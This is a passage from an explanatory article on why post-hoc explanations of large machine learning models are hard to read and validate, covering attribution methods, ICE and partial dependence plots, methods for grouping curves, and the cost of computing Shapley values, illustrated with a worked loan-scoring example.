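# Why explanations of large and high-dimensional machine learning models are hard to read and to validate

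## What does a post-hoc explanation claim about a model?

Explainable artificial intelligence is research that tries to make the behaviour of machine learning models understandable to people. A machine learning model is a function that turns inputs into a prediction, and training adjusts its internal parameters until its predictions fit past examples. Lundberg and Lee (2017) remark in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that a simple model is its own best explanation, because it represents itself perfectly and is easy to understand. A neural network with millions of parameters also represents itself perfectly, but it is too large for anyone to follow.

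Researchers produce post-hoc explanations for large, high-dimensional models. These are descriptions of a model's behaviour that a separate method generates after training, in the form of curves, importance scores, highlighted pixels or written reasons. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) reviews more than 110 explanation methods for language-processing models alone. With many inputs or many cases, the explanation becomes too long to read, and there is usually no known correct explanation to compare it with.

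### A loan model with three inputs

Suppose a lender trains a model to score loan applications. It has three features (a feature is one input variable of a model): yearly income and existing debt, both in thousands, and years at the current address. The lender approves any score of 50 or more. Suppose too that training happened to produce this formula, for incomes up to 60:

score = 30 + income + 2 × years − debt × (60 − income) / 20

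Anyone can read this model's formula without help and check statements about the model against it. The last term contains an interaction, which means that one feature's effect depends on the value of another. Here, each thousand of debt subtracts one point at an income of 40 and two points at an income of 20.

The average applicant earns 40, owes 10, has lived at the same address for five years and scores 70. One applicant earns 20, owes 20 and moved a year ago. She scores 12, and the lender turns her down.

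A global explanation describes the model over all applicants, such as "debt weighs more heavily on people with low incomes". A local explanation concerns a single decision, such as the rejected loan application in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017). An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve is a local explanation that shows how this applicant's score changes with her income when her debt and address are held fixed. Her score rises two points per thousand of income and reaches 50 at an income of 39. The average of these curves over all applicants is a partial dependence plot.

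Another kind of explanation is an attribution, a list of scores for how much each feature contributed to one output. Most attribution methods rely on perturbation, which means deliberately changing an input to see how the output changes. They also need a baseline, the reference input (or distribution of inputs) against which they measure contributions. For example, an income of 20 is low against a baseline of 40 but contributes nothing against a baseline of 20.

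### Four ways to score the same decision

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one feature changes very slightly from its current value. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied it to image classifiers. The method takes a model and an image and gives each pixel a number, which is largest for the pixels that need the least change to move the class score.

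*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which generates many perturbed copies of one case and collects a model's prediction on each. It then fits a small linear model to those predictions, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and returns a short list of the linear model's coefficients.

SHAP is Lundberg and Lee's family of methods for estimating Shapley values, an idea from game theory. It takes a model, one case and some background data, and gives each feature a number. The numbers add up to the difference between the prediction for this case and the average prediction. Each number is the feature's average contribution over all orders in which features could be added.

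Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, takes a network, one input and a baseline input. It averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline x′ to input x, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

These numbers, too, add up to the difference in output between input and baseline.

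The Shapley calculation for the rejected applicant uses the average applicant as the baseline. Lowering her income from 40 to 20 reduces the score by 30 if income changes first, and by 40 if her debt has already risen to 20. The average is a loss of 35. The same procedure gives debt a loss of 15. Address doesn't interact with the other features, so Lundberg and Lee's shortcut for linear models applies, and its contribution is the weight times the distance from the mean, 2 × (1 − 5) = −8. Integrated Gradients gives the same three numbers by a different calculation. For income, the gradient rises steadily from 1.5 at the baseline to 2 at the applicant, and its average of 1.75 times the change of −20 is −35.

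| Explanation of the score of 12 | Income | Debt | Years at address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (or LIME with very small perturbations) | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| SHAP or Integrated Gradients, against the average applicant (score 70) | −35 | −15 | −8 |
| The same, against an applicant with income 20, no debt and five years at one address (score 60) | 0 | −40 | −8 |

SHAP and Integrated Gradients happen to agree on this formula, but they can differ on others. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients credits the whole output to the first input, while the Shapley method credits half to each. They concede that preferring one result to the other seems somewhat subjective. Their objection to plain gradients is stronger. If a function rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the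 gradient on the flat part is zero, even though the feature raised the output from 0 to 1.

Which feature mattered most in the applicant's rejection depends on how it is measured. By the gradient, three features tie. Compared with the average applicant, it is income, and compared with a debt-free person on the same income, it is debt. All three rows of the table are correct calculations from the same formula. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys such methods and concludes that none is free of assumptions, and that an attribution is meaningful only together with the baseline and the other choices behind it.

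*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) argues that an explanation is a summary statistic of a function, much as a mean is a summary statistic of a data set, and that it has an interpretation only if it is clear how it relates to some ordinary question. The statement "with an income of 39 you would have been approved" meets this condition because it answers what would have to change. Attributions mostly fail it, the paper argues, because the methods are all meant to measure importance but give different results, so they cannot all be measuring the same thing. The loan example suggests a slightly milder conclusion. Each row answers an exact question, such as what one more unit would do or how the score got from 70 to 12, and the problem arises when the row is labelled "importance" without stating that question.

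### Faithful, plausible, or true of the world

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that earlier work often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful.

Suppose the lender buys a text generator trained on loan officers' old letters, and the letter it writes to the rejected applicant gives her short credit history as the reason. Any loan officer would find that plausible, but the explanation is entirely unfaithful because the lender's model doesn't take length of credit history as an input. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. They call a plausible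 but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case in that setting. Lyu and colleagues add that researchers have shown how unfaithful explanations can hide a model's reliance on race or gender in decisions about reoffending, college admission and credit.

An explanation can also be accurate but seem implausible. In the formula that rejected the applicant, one more year at the same address counts exactly as much as another thousand in income, which most people in the trade would find hard to believe. Ribeiro and colleagues report a real case, in which they trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out data, but LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The training data support this explanation, since "Posting" appears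 in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class. Anyone who dismissed the explanation as absurd would have missed the best evidence that the classifier was broken.

An explanation can be faithful to a model and still be wrong about the world. For example, the lender's old records might have come from two branches, one in a town where people rarely moved and most borrowers repaid, and the other in a city where short-term rentals were common, a factory had closed, and many borrowers defaulted. Years at an address would then mostly indicate which branch an application came from. The statement "a recent move lowered this score by 8 points" would be faithful to the model, and it sounds sensible because stability suggests reliability, but it would be wrong as an explanation of why people repay loans.

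Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that improving a model's reliability or an explanation's faithfulness cannot by itself establish that the model works the way the world does. Researchers check reliability by comparing the model's outputs with outcomes in the world, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither comparison uses any information about how the world produces those outcomes.

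Oh and Jin's clearest case comes from chest X-rays. In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect a viral respiratory infection. The maps of influential pixels highlighted, among other things, laterality markers, the small labels that show which side of the body is which. An experiment confirmed that the maps were faithful. When the researchers swapped the markers between images of an infected and an uninfected patient, the output shifted much more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. But the positive and negative images had come from different sources, and the markers indicated the source. The networks' performance fell by about half at new hospitals. Oh and Jin then suppose a confound that holds in every population anyone can test, and suggest that the way hospitals position patients could be one. A model that relies on positioning would make the same predictions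 on all available data as a model that relies on disease, so no amount of further validation would distinguish them. Distinguishing them would require a patient who is ill but positioned like a healthy one, and somebody would already have to know something about the disease to produce or find that patient.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, but the X-ray case also supports using explanations, since a faithful one helped expose the shortcut. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) is more hopeful. It argues that scientific models simplify too, and that a simplified explanation can still give insight if its users keep track of where it departs from the truth and have bounded and validated it. This position is closer to Oh and Jin's than it looks, because they accept explanations as a source of hypotheses, given outside corroboration, and validation against the world is a form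 of outside corroboration.

The aim of an explanation can affect which attribution to compute. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compares two versions of Shapley values, one that changes each feature independently and one that follows the correlations between features. The independent version was the better guide to changing a loan-style model's prediction. The correlated version recovered more of the truly relevant features in a test on biological data with a model that used few features.

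### Nothing to mark it against

Researchers can measure plausibility by asking people, and truth about the world is a question for the relevant science. Faithfulness is harder to assess. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot judge it, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can collect a set of correct explanations to test a method against. The loan example is an exception because its formula is known. Without the formula, −35, −15 and −8 would look no better than −20, −30 and −8, which also add up to −58.

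This is a little too strong if taken literally. A person can know a good deal about a model without understanding it, such as which inputs it has and what it returns for any case she tries. She can refute the letter about credit history from the list of inputs alone, and confirm with a single query that an income of 39 would have brought approval. But she can't tell from any single query whether 35 points is the right share for income, because that depends on the baseline and on a rule for dividing the interaction with debt.

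Researchers therefore measure faithfulness indirectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these measures rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. They can also contradict one another about the same explanation. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces these conflicts to choices about what the explanation claims about the model, which comparisons are relevant to that claim, and how to combine the results. Its case study is the adverse action notice, in which a lender tells a rejected applicant the reasons for the decision. It finds that this setting justifies some of these choices but leaves others open.

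Jacovi and Goldberg also recommend against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question. It is more useful to ask how faithful an explanation is, and over what range of inputs. An explanation approximates the model, so it loses information and will differ from the model on some inputs. For example, the gradient of the loan model is exact for tiny changes, but using it to predict the effect of changing the rejected applicant into the average one gives a gain of 68 points, while the model gives 58.

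Doshi-Velez and Kim sort the ways of evaluating explanations into three levels, by how close each comes to real use:

- **Real tasks with experts** (application-grounded evaluation). Loan officers review actual rejections with and without the explanation, and the experimenter counts how many of the model's errors they catch. An important comparison is how much an explanation from another person would have helped.
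- **Simplified tasks with people** (human-grounded evaluation). Lay participants pick the better of two explanations, or work out what would have to change for a different result. In forward simulation they receive an explanation and an applicant's details and must predict the model's output, right or wrong.
- **Computed proxies** (functionally-grounded evaluation). No people take part. A formula stands in for quality, such as the number of features in the explanation.

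Evaluations lower on this list cost less, but they give less direct evidence that an explanation helps anyone. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider computed proxies most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or measure in question, but they also accept proxies when a method is immature or human experiments would be unethical.

An explanation can be useful even in the most realistic evaluation without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights would reflect how the model reached its answer.

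## Why do ICE plots become unreadable, and what can be done about it?

ICE plots become hard to read because there are so many curves. The plot for one feature contains a curve for every case, and a model has a plot for every feature. Each point on a curve is an actual output of the model for a stated input, so an ICE plot cannot misrepresent the model in the way that an invented reason in a letter can.

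### From one curve to a plot

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, introduced ICE plots as an extension of the partial dependence plot (PDP), which Friedman had proposed in 2001. The procedure for one feature is:

1. Take one case and keep all its other features at their actual values.
2. Replace the chosen feature with each value on a grid in turn, and record the model's output each time.
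3. Join the outputs into a curve, and mark the point at the case's actual value.
4. Repeat for every other case.

Write f for the model, x for the value put into the chosen feature, and cᵢ for the other features of case i. Then:

ICE curve of case i: fᵢ(x) = f(x, cᵢ)

PDP: f̄(x) = (1/N) × Σᵢ f(x, cᵢ)

The PDP needs exactly the same model queries as the ICE plot, but the averaging throws most of the results away.

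In the loan model, the rejected applicant's income curve is 2 × income − 28, the average applicant's is 1.5 × income + 10, and that of an applicant with no debt and five years at one address is income + 40. The slopes differ because income interacts with debt. The PDP for these three people has a slope of 1.5, which is too shallow for the rejected applicant and too steep for the one with no debt. It is still a fair summary, since all three scores rise with income.

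### An average that hides the effect

Goldstein and colleagues' main example shows how badly the average can fail. They drew 1,000 cases with three features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, and generated the outcome from this formula:

Y = 0.2·X1 − 5·X2 + 10·X2·1[X3 ≥ 0] + noise

The term 1[X3 ≥ 0] equals 1 when X3 is zero or more and 0 otherwise. They trained a boosted ensemble of decision trees on these cases and plotted its predictions against X2.

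When X3 is negative, the last term disappears and the curve for X2 has a slope of −5. When X3 is zero or more, the slope is −5 + 10 = +5. About half the cases fall on each side, so the average slope is zero and the PDP is flat. Anyone who saw only the PDP would conclude that X2 has no effect. The ICE plot shows two bundles of lines, one rising and one falling, which cross in the middle.

The PDP for X3 is also flat, because as X3 passes zero, each case's prediction jumps by 10·X2, which is positive for half the cases and negative for the rest. Only the PDP for X1 has a slope, but X1 changes the prediction by 0.4 over its whole range, while X2 changes it by 10. Ranking the three features by their PDPs would put them in almost exactly the wrong order.

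Liu and Hiabu (2026) give the general reason in *Beyond Additive Decompositions*. Any model's output can be split into a constant, a main effect for each feature, and interaction terms. A feature's PDP equals the constant plus its main effect, so it omits the interactions. In the example, X2 has no main effect, so its PDP is flat.

The same thing happens with real data. Goldstein and colleagues modelled depression scores for 156 patients who had received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The PDP for treatment was flat, but the individual curves ranged from 3 points better to 3 points worse on the drug, a span of almost 20% of the range of observed scores. The model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from the drug for unmarried ones.

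### What goes wrong as the data grow

With 1,000 cases, the curves start to cover one another. Even if they are spread evenly, a plot 500 pixels high has two curves for every row of pixels. Goldstein and colleagues drew only a fraction of the curves for a set of 5,000 wines to prevent clutter. In *SpICE*, da Silva, Alvarez-Castro and colleagues (2023) worked with 70,817 apartments for sale in Montevideo. They point out that overplotting is particularly damaging to ICE plots because their purpose is to show how cases differ.

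Differences in height can also hide differences in shape. The two bundles in the example are easy to see because the curves have nearly the same height in the middle, where only X1 separates them. If the formula had another term, 20·X4, with X4 also between −1 and 1, the curves would be spread over a height of 40, while each one rose or fell by only 10. The plot would look like a mesh, even though the effect of X2 would be unchanged.

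Even a clear ICE plot doesn't show which feature interacts with the plotted one. In the plot for X2, two bundles of lines show that another feature reverses X2's effect, but not that this feature is X3.

Then there is the number of plots. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, recommend PDPs and ICE plots to clinical researchers who want to know how changing one variable affects predicted risk. Their heart disease data have 11 features, which means 11 plots and 55 possible pairs of features. A model with 1,821 features and 1,000 cases is a different matter:

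| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ICE plots | one per feature | 1,821 |
| Curves | 1,821 × 1,000 | 1,821,000 |
| Possible pair plots | 1,821 × 1,820 / 2 | 1,657,110 |
| Model queries on a 50-point grid | 1,821 × 1,000 × 50 | 91,050,000 |

At a millisecond per query, a computer would finish the curves in about 25 hours, but a person who spent ten seconds on each pair plot would need 192 days of continuous viewing.

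### Redrawing the same curves

Centring deals with the differences in height. A centred ICE plot subtracts from each curve its own value at a chosen point x*:

centred curve of case i = f(x, cᵢ) − f(x*, cᵢ)

All the curves then meet at zero at x*. Goldstein and colleagues found the plots easiest to interpret when x* was the lowest or highest observed value of the feature. With X2 centred at −1, the crossing curves produced by the extra term 20·X4 become two lines, one ending at +10 and the other at −10. In Goldstein and colleagues' model of Boston house prices, the ordinary plot for the age of the houses was hard to interpret. The centred plot showed predicted prices rising with age in some districts and falling in others, with differences of up to about 14% of the range of prices.

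Centring removes the level of each prediction, and users sometimes need that level. A centred income plot would show the rejected loan applicant's score rising twice as fast as a debt-free applicant's, but it would not show that her score starts at 12 or where it crosses the approval line at 50. The choice of x* also matters because an erratic prediction there shifts the whole curve.

A derivative ICE plot shows the slope of each curve instead of its height. If the feature does not interact with other features, the curves all have the same slope at each value and the plot is a single line. The example would give two flat lines, at −5 and +5. Goldstein and colleagues add a panel underneath with the standard deviation of the slopes at each value, which shows where in the range the feature interacts with others. For the Boston houses, the slopes were near zero up to an age of about 60 and then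 spread out in both directions.

However, an ensemble of decision trees produces a step-shaped curve, whose slope is zero on each step and undefined at each jump. Goldstein and colleagues therefore smooth each curve before computing its slope. Their derivative plot for X3 places the interaction between −0.025 and 0.025, although in the formula it occurs at exactly zero. The smoothing may account for some of that width.

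Colouring the curves by a second feature can identify the source of an interaction. Goldstein and colleagues coloured the Boston curves by whether a district's houses had more rooms than the median. The curves for larger houses mostly rose with age, and those for smaller houses mostly fell. In the three-feature example, colouring the X2 curves by X3 separates the bundles perfectly, while colouring them by X1 leaves both colours in both bundles.

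But the user has to guess which feature to colour by. With three features there are two candidates for each plot, and with 1,821 there are 1,820. Colour can also miss an interaction that involves more than two features. If the slope of X2 were +5 when X3 and X4 had the same sign and −5 when they had opposite signs, colouring by X3 or X4 alone would show an even mixture of both slopes in each colour.

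### Drawing fewer curves

Transparent lines look darker where many overlap. This keeps the main bundles visible, but a curve that few cases share almost disappears. Da Silva and colleagues consider transparency unsuited to line plots when used alone.

The modelling software h2o limits its ICE plots to ten curves, for cases at the deciles of the observed outcome. The plot stays readable for any number of cases, but da Silva and colleagues call it oversimplified, and some arithmetic supports them. If 5% of cases respond differently from the rest, and the difference is unrelated to their outcomes, ten curves will miss all of them about 60% of the time. A random sample of 100 curves would miss them less than 1% of the time, but would still miss a group of 1% more than a third of the time.

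da Silva and colleagues suggest a stratified sample with transparent lines, which means drawing some curves from each of several chosen groups. This protects small groups, provided that someone already knows which groups to choose. An ICE plot is most useful for finding groups that nobody expected, and sampling is weakest at exactly that.

### Grouping curves that look alike

An algorithm can also sort the curves into groups and draw one line for each group, instead of dropping curves. *VINE* (Britton, 2019) does this for each feature in three steps. It first clusters the curves by their slopes. For each cluster, it then looks for the single yes-or-no condition, such as "working day = no", that best separates the cluster's members from all other cases. Finally, it merges clusters whose conditions use the same feature and direction and have cut-offs within 5% of that feature's range. The plot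 shows the PDP in black and the average curve of each cluster in colour, with its condition alongside.

In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, the PDP for the hour of the day had peaks at the morning and evening rush hours. VINE found a separate cluster for weekends and holidays, in which rentals rose more gradually and the peaks were much weaker. It found this cluster without the user having to suspect beforehand that working days mattered.

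Britton checked VINE's conditions against the H-statistic, which measures how far the joint effect of two features departs from the sum of their separate effects. Across three data sets, the feature in the condition was among the three strongest interacting features in 60% to 66% of cases, compared with 23% to 30% for a random choice. This is evidence that the conditions reflect real interactions, but more than a third of them used a feature outside the top three. Some of these may still be right, since an interaction can be strong over a narrow range and weak overall.

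Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, found a case where VINE fails. They simulated 500 data points in which the slope of X2 is 16, 8, 0 or −8, depending on two other features. With the number of clusters set to two, VINE divided the curves sensibly. With it set to five, VINE merged the clusters into three, two of which still mixed curves of different shapes. One likely reason is that describing each of the four true groups takes two conditions, such as "X3 = 0 and X1 > 0", and VINE allows only one. Users also have to choose the number of clusters without knowing how many groups there are.

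Clustering also adds computation, because VINE compares every pair of curves for each feature. With 1,821 features and 1,000 cases, that makes about 910 million comparisons.

da Silva and colleagues group curves by location as well as shape. Their method, SpICE, measures how much two apartments differ in their curves and how far apart they are, and a setting between 0 and 1 decides how much weight distance receives. The groups can then appear on a map, which is easier to interpret than a list of conditions. More weight on distance gives tidier districts, but the curves within each district may agree less.

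### Scoring a plot by what a reader could recover from it

Britton also proposed a way to compare such plots, called the information ceiling. A program simulates a reader trying to recover the model's prediction for each case from the plots alone. For each feature, it finds the relevant curve and reads off the change at the case's actual value. It then adds these changes to the average prediction and compares the total with the model's real output. The score is r², the share of the variation in the model's predictions that the recovered predictions account for.

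In a partial dependence plot, the relevant curve is the PDP. In an ICE plot it is the case's own curve, and in a VINE plot it is the curve whose condition the case meets. VINE scored higher than the PDP on all three data sets, which covered diabetes, Boston house prices and bicycle rentals. It also scored higher than the ICE plot on two of the three, where the ICE plot scored barely higher than the PDP.

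Surprisingly, a case's own curves do worse than a group average. Britton suspects that ICE curves are unstable because they extrapolate to unusual inputs, and that averaging reduces this instability. Another possible cause is that adding up a case's curves counts the same interaction more than once. In Goldstein and colleagues' formula, the prediction for a case with X2 = 0.8 and X3 = 0.5 is 4, ignoring the small effect of X1. If each curve is centred on its own average, the case's curves for X2 and X3 each give +4, because both contain the same interaction, so they add up to 8.

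Over all cases, this double counting gives the ICE plot a score of 0, the same as the flat PDPs. VINE's curve for X3 is an average over many cases and gives only +2.5, so it overshoots by less and scores 0.25. A reader with an ordinary, uncentred ICE plot could still recover the prediction exactly from the marked point on any one of the case's curves.

Britton says that the score is a limit for someone who interprets the plot in this way. The score can be badly wrong as a general measure of how much information a plot contains when interactions are strong. The result that VINE improves on the PDP is more reliable, because the two differ only in whether they separate the groups.

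### Splitting the cases so that their curves agree

VINE forms groups first and looks for descriptions afterwards. REPID, the method of Herbinger and colleagues, considers only groups that have a simple description from the start. It centres each curve on its own average, then measures how much the curves in a region disagree:

risk of a region = Σₖ Σᵢ (centred curve of case i at xₖ − average centred curve of the region at xₖ)²

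The sums run over all grid points xₖ and all cases i in the region. The program tries every cut-off on every other feature, adds the risks of the two resulting regions, and keeps the split with the lowest total. It then repeats the search within each region. Herbinger and colleagues prove that this risk depends only on interactions with the chosen feature, so a strong main effect cannot influence which split is chosen.

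Suppose the model in Goldstein and colleagues' example has learned the formula exactly, the 1,000 cases are spread evenly, and the grid for X2 is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The centred curves are lines with slopes of −5 and +5, and their average is zero everywhere. At X2 = 1 every curve is 5 away from the average, so the squared distances there add up to 1,000 × 25 = 25,000. The total over all five grid points is 62,500.

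| Split | Total risk for X2 |
|---|---|
| None | 62,500 |
| X1, at any value | 62,500 |
| X3 at 0.5 | 41,667 |
| X3 at 0 | 0 |

Splitting on X1 leaves both slopes in each half. Splitting X3 at 0.5 gives one region of 250 cases with the same slope, but the other 750 cases are still mixed. Splitting X3 at 0 separates the two slopes completely, which reduces the plot of 1,000 curves to two lines. The prediction falls as X2 increases when X3 is negative, and rises otherwise.

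REPID handles one feature at a time and can divide the cases differently for each, so a user who wants to understand several features may have several sets of regions to remember. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) presents a more general method called GADGET, which adds up the risks of all the features of interest and looks for a single set of regions that reduces the total. GADGET can also work with other kinds of effect plot, including plots of SHAP values.

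One test of GADGET used a close variant of the same example, in which the slope of X1 is +3 or −3 depending on whether X3 is positive. A small neural network learned the relationship from 500 cases. GADGET made one split, at X3 = −0.003, which removed about 99% of the variation among the curves of all three features.

Real models seldom divide so neatly. Each further round of splitting can double the number of regions, and Herbinger and colleagues let the user decide when to stop. Many regions are accurate but hard to interpret, while the averages of a few regions still hide some disagreement between individual curves. The researchers' goodness-of-fit score measures how much of this disagreement splitting has removed, from 0 when it has removed none to 1 when the regional curves match all the individual ones.

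The search can also miss an interaction because it considers one split at a time. If the slope of X2 depends on whether X3 and X4 have the same sign, a split on X3 or X4 alone leaves both halves as mixed as before. A search that stops when the risk no longer falls would stop there, although two rounds of splitting would have separated the slopes completely.

Herbinger and colleagues warn that, with thousands of features, GADGET requires a lot of computation and may split on interactions that aren't real. They suggest first filtering the features by shuffling the outcomes among the cases, retraining the model on the shuffled data, and measuring again how much each feature's curves disagree. After many repetitions, the procedure keeps only the features whose original disagreement is larger than shuffled data would produce. For the model with 1,821 features, 100 repetitions would require 100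 rounds of training and about 9.1 billion queries. Even if no feature passed the filter, the user would have 1,821 PDPs to look at.

### Replacing the plot with a few numbers

ICE plots can be summarized as numbers, which are easier to sort. In *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025) compute the standard deviation of each ICE curve, which measures how much the prediction varies along it. The mean of these values over all cases is the feature's importance. Their spread indicates interactions, because it shows the feature matters more for some cases than others. An older measure uses the standard deviation of the PDP instead.

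These are the values for Goldstein and colleagues' formula:

| Feature | Standard deviation of the PDP | Mean over the ICE curves | Spread over the ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |
| X2 | 0 | 2.89 | 0 |
| X3 | 0 | 2.50 | 1.44 |

The mean corrects the ranking by placing X2 and X3 far ahead of X1. The spread shows the interaction for X3 but not for X2, because a line with a slope of −5 varies exactly as much as one with a slope of +5.

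Palar and colleagues use another measure to catch such reversals. They compute the correlation between each curve and the PDP, and report how much these correlations vary. If 520 of the 1,000 cases had a positive slope, the PDP would rise slightly, 520 curves would have a correlation of +1 with it, and 480 would have −1, which is nearly the largest possible variation. If the PDP is almost completely flat, the correlation becomes meaningless, and they advise the user to inspect the curves themselves.

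For 1,821 features, this turns 1.8 million curves into 5,463 numbers, which a user can sort to find the few dozen plots worth opening. The computer still has to query the model 91 million times, and the numbers don't show which features interact with each other. For that, Palar and colleagues recommend colouring the curves or using a separate measure for pairs of features. Their demonstrations have five, five and nine features, so they provide no direct evidence about models with thousands.

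Liu and Hiabu propose changing the model instead. Their model is a sum of stages. Each stage is the difference between two products, and each factor in a product is a positive function of one feature. A feature's PDP for any one product has exactly the same shape as that feature's factor, so the plots show the parts from which the model computes its predictions, including interactions. This only helps someone who can replace the model, and a model with many stages and features would again produce thousands of curves.

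### Telling a pattern from noise

Diverging curves may not reflect a real interaction, because a flexible model will fit some interactions to noise. Goldstein and colleagues propose a test similar to a police line-up. They fit a model without interactions to the data, generate 19 artificial data sets from it, and train the original kind of model on each one. The viewer sees the 19 resulting ICE plots mixed with the real one and tries to pick out the plot that looks different. A viewer who guessed would pick the real plot one time in 20.

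Goldstein and colleagues judge the real plot clearly identifiable among the artificial ones in the depression data. In the wine data, they find the real plot for pH easy to confuse with an artificial one, and they conclude that the evidence for an interaction is modest. The wine plot had looked convincing on its own, with predicted quality rising with pH in wines with more alcohol and falling in those with less.

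The authors made these judgements themselves and report no trial with other viewers. Britton uses a computer program in place of a human reader, and leaves the question of whether VINE is useful to data scientists to later work. The evidence in this section therefore shows that the methods can reduce thousands of curves to a few lines or numbers, and how much of the model's behaviour they preserve. Experiments with people are needed to find out how much of that behaviour a reader understands.

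## What happens to attribution scores when a model has thousands of inputs?

An attribution gives each feature one score per prediction, so a model with 1,821 features produces 1,821 scores for a single prediction. That is far fewer than the 1.8 million curves produced by drawing one per feature for every case, but still more than anyone will read. Exact Shapley values are also infeasible to compute for most models of this size, and with so many features, some will look important by chance.

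### The exact calculation

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, write the Shapley value of feature j as:

φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! × (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here p is the number of features, and S runs over every set of features that leaves out j. The value v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and all others have their baseline values. For the rejected loan applicant and the average applicant, there are eight such outputs:

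| Features at the rejected applicant's values | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 70 |
| Income | 40 |
| Debt | 60 |
| Years at address | 62 |
| Income and debt | 20 |
| Income and years | 32 |
| Debt and years | 52 |
| All three | 12 |

Income's value combines four differences, one for each set that leaves income out:

(1/3)(40 − 70) + (1/6)(20 − 60) + (1/6)(32 − 62) + (1/3)(12 − 52) = −35

Each fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly those features come before income, so the formula agrees with the earlier calculation.

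Each additional feature doubles the number of subsets, so p features have 2^p. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, 30 have about 1.07 billion, and for 1,821 features the number of subsets has 549 digits. With one query per subset and a millisecond per query, ten features take about a second and 30 take more than 12 days. If the baseline is a sample of 100 people instead of one average person, each subset needs 100 queries.

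### Estimating the scores

Since a Shapley value is an average over orderings, a program can estimate it from a random sample of them. It starts from the baseline, switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time in random order, and records the change in score at each step. It repeats this for m orderings and averages the changes for each feature. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) states that the variance of the estimate falls as 1/m. The typical error therefore falls as 1/√m, so halving it takes four times as many queries.

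In the loan model, income contributes −30 or −40 points depending on the order, so its contribution has a standard deviation of 5 across orderings. The typical error in its average contribution is 0.5 points after 100 orderings and 0.25 after 400. Only interactions between inputs cause this sampling error. Years at the address contributes −8 in every ordering, so one ordering is enough.

Running 100 orderings of 1,821 features takes about 182,000 queries. That is three minutes at a millisecond per query, but two days for a large language model that needs a second per query. Small errors also matter more when there are many features. If the applicant's 58-point shortfall were spread evenly over 1,821 features, each would contribute about 0.03 points, and errors of 0.5 points would put the features in the wrong order.

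Other estimators use the queries more efficiently. KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, samples subsets of the inputs and fits a linear model to the outputs, with weights chosen so that its coefficients estimate the Shapley values. *PolySHAP* (2026) instead fits a polynomial, which can represent interactions between inputs, and finds that higher-degree polynomials give more accurate Shapley values. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) develops bootstrap methods that estimate the uncertainty of each score by resampling the queries already made. A user with 1,821 scores needs such estimates to tell which differences between scores are larger than the estimation error.

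Some models don't need sampling. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) notes that researchers have designed exact algorithms for models whose structure is known. In a decision tree, each leaf depends only on the questions that lead to it. A leaf six questions deep involves at most six features, so a program can ignore the other 1,815 when it computes that leaf's share. It then adds up the shares over all leaves and trees. For neural networks, Integrated Gradients also avoids evaluating all 2^p subsets, because each gradient calculation covers every feature at once, but its scores can differ from Shapley values.

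*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) says SHAP takes too much computation for large-scale problems. This is true of the exact formula applied to an arbitrary model, and of sampling when each query is slow, but not of SHAP on tree ensembles.

### Finding combinations of inputs

A single score per feature can hide the effect of features acting together. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately credit "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment, although the two words are positive only together. Scoring combinations is much harder, because 1,821 features form 1.66 million pairs and about a billion triples. Earlier methods listed every combination up to a given size and could handle about 20 inputs.

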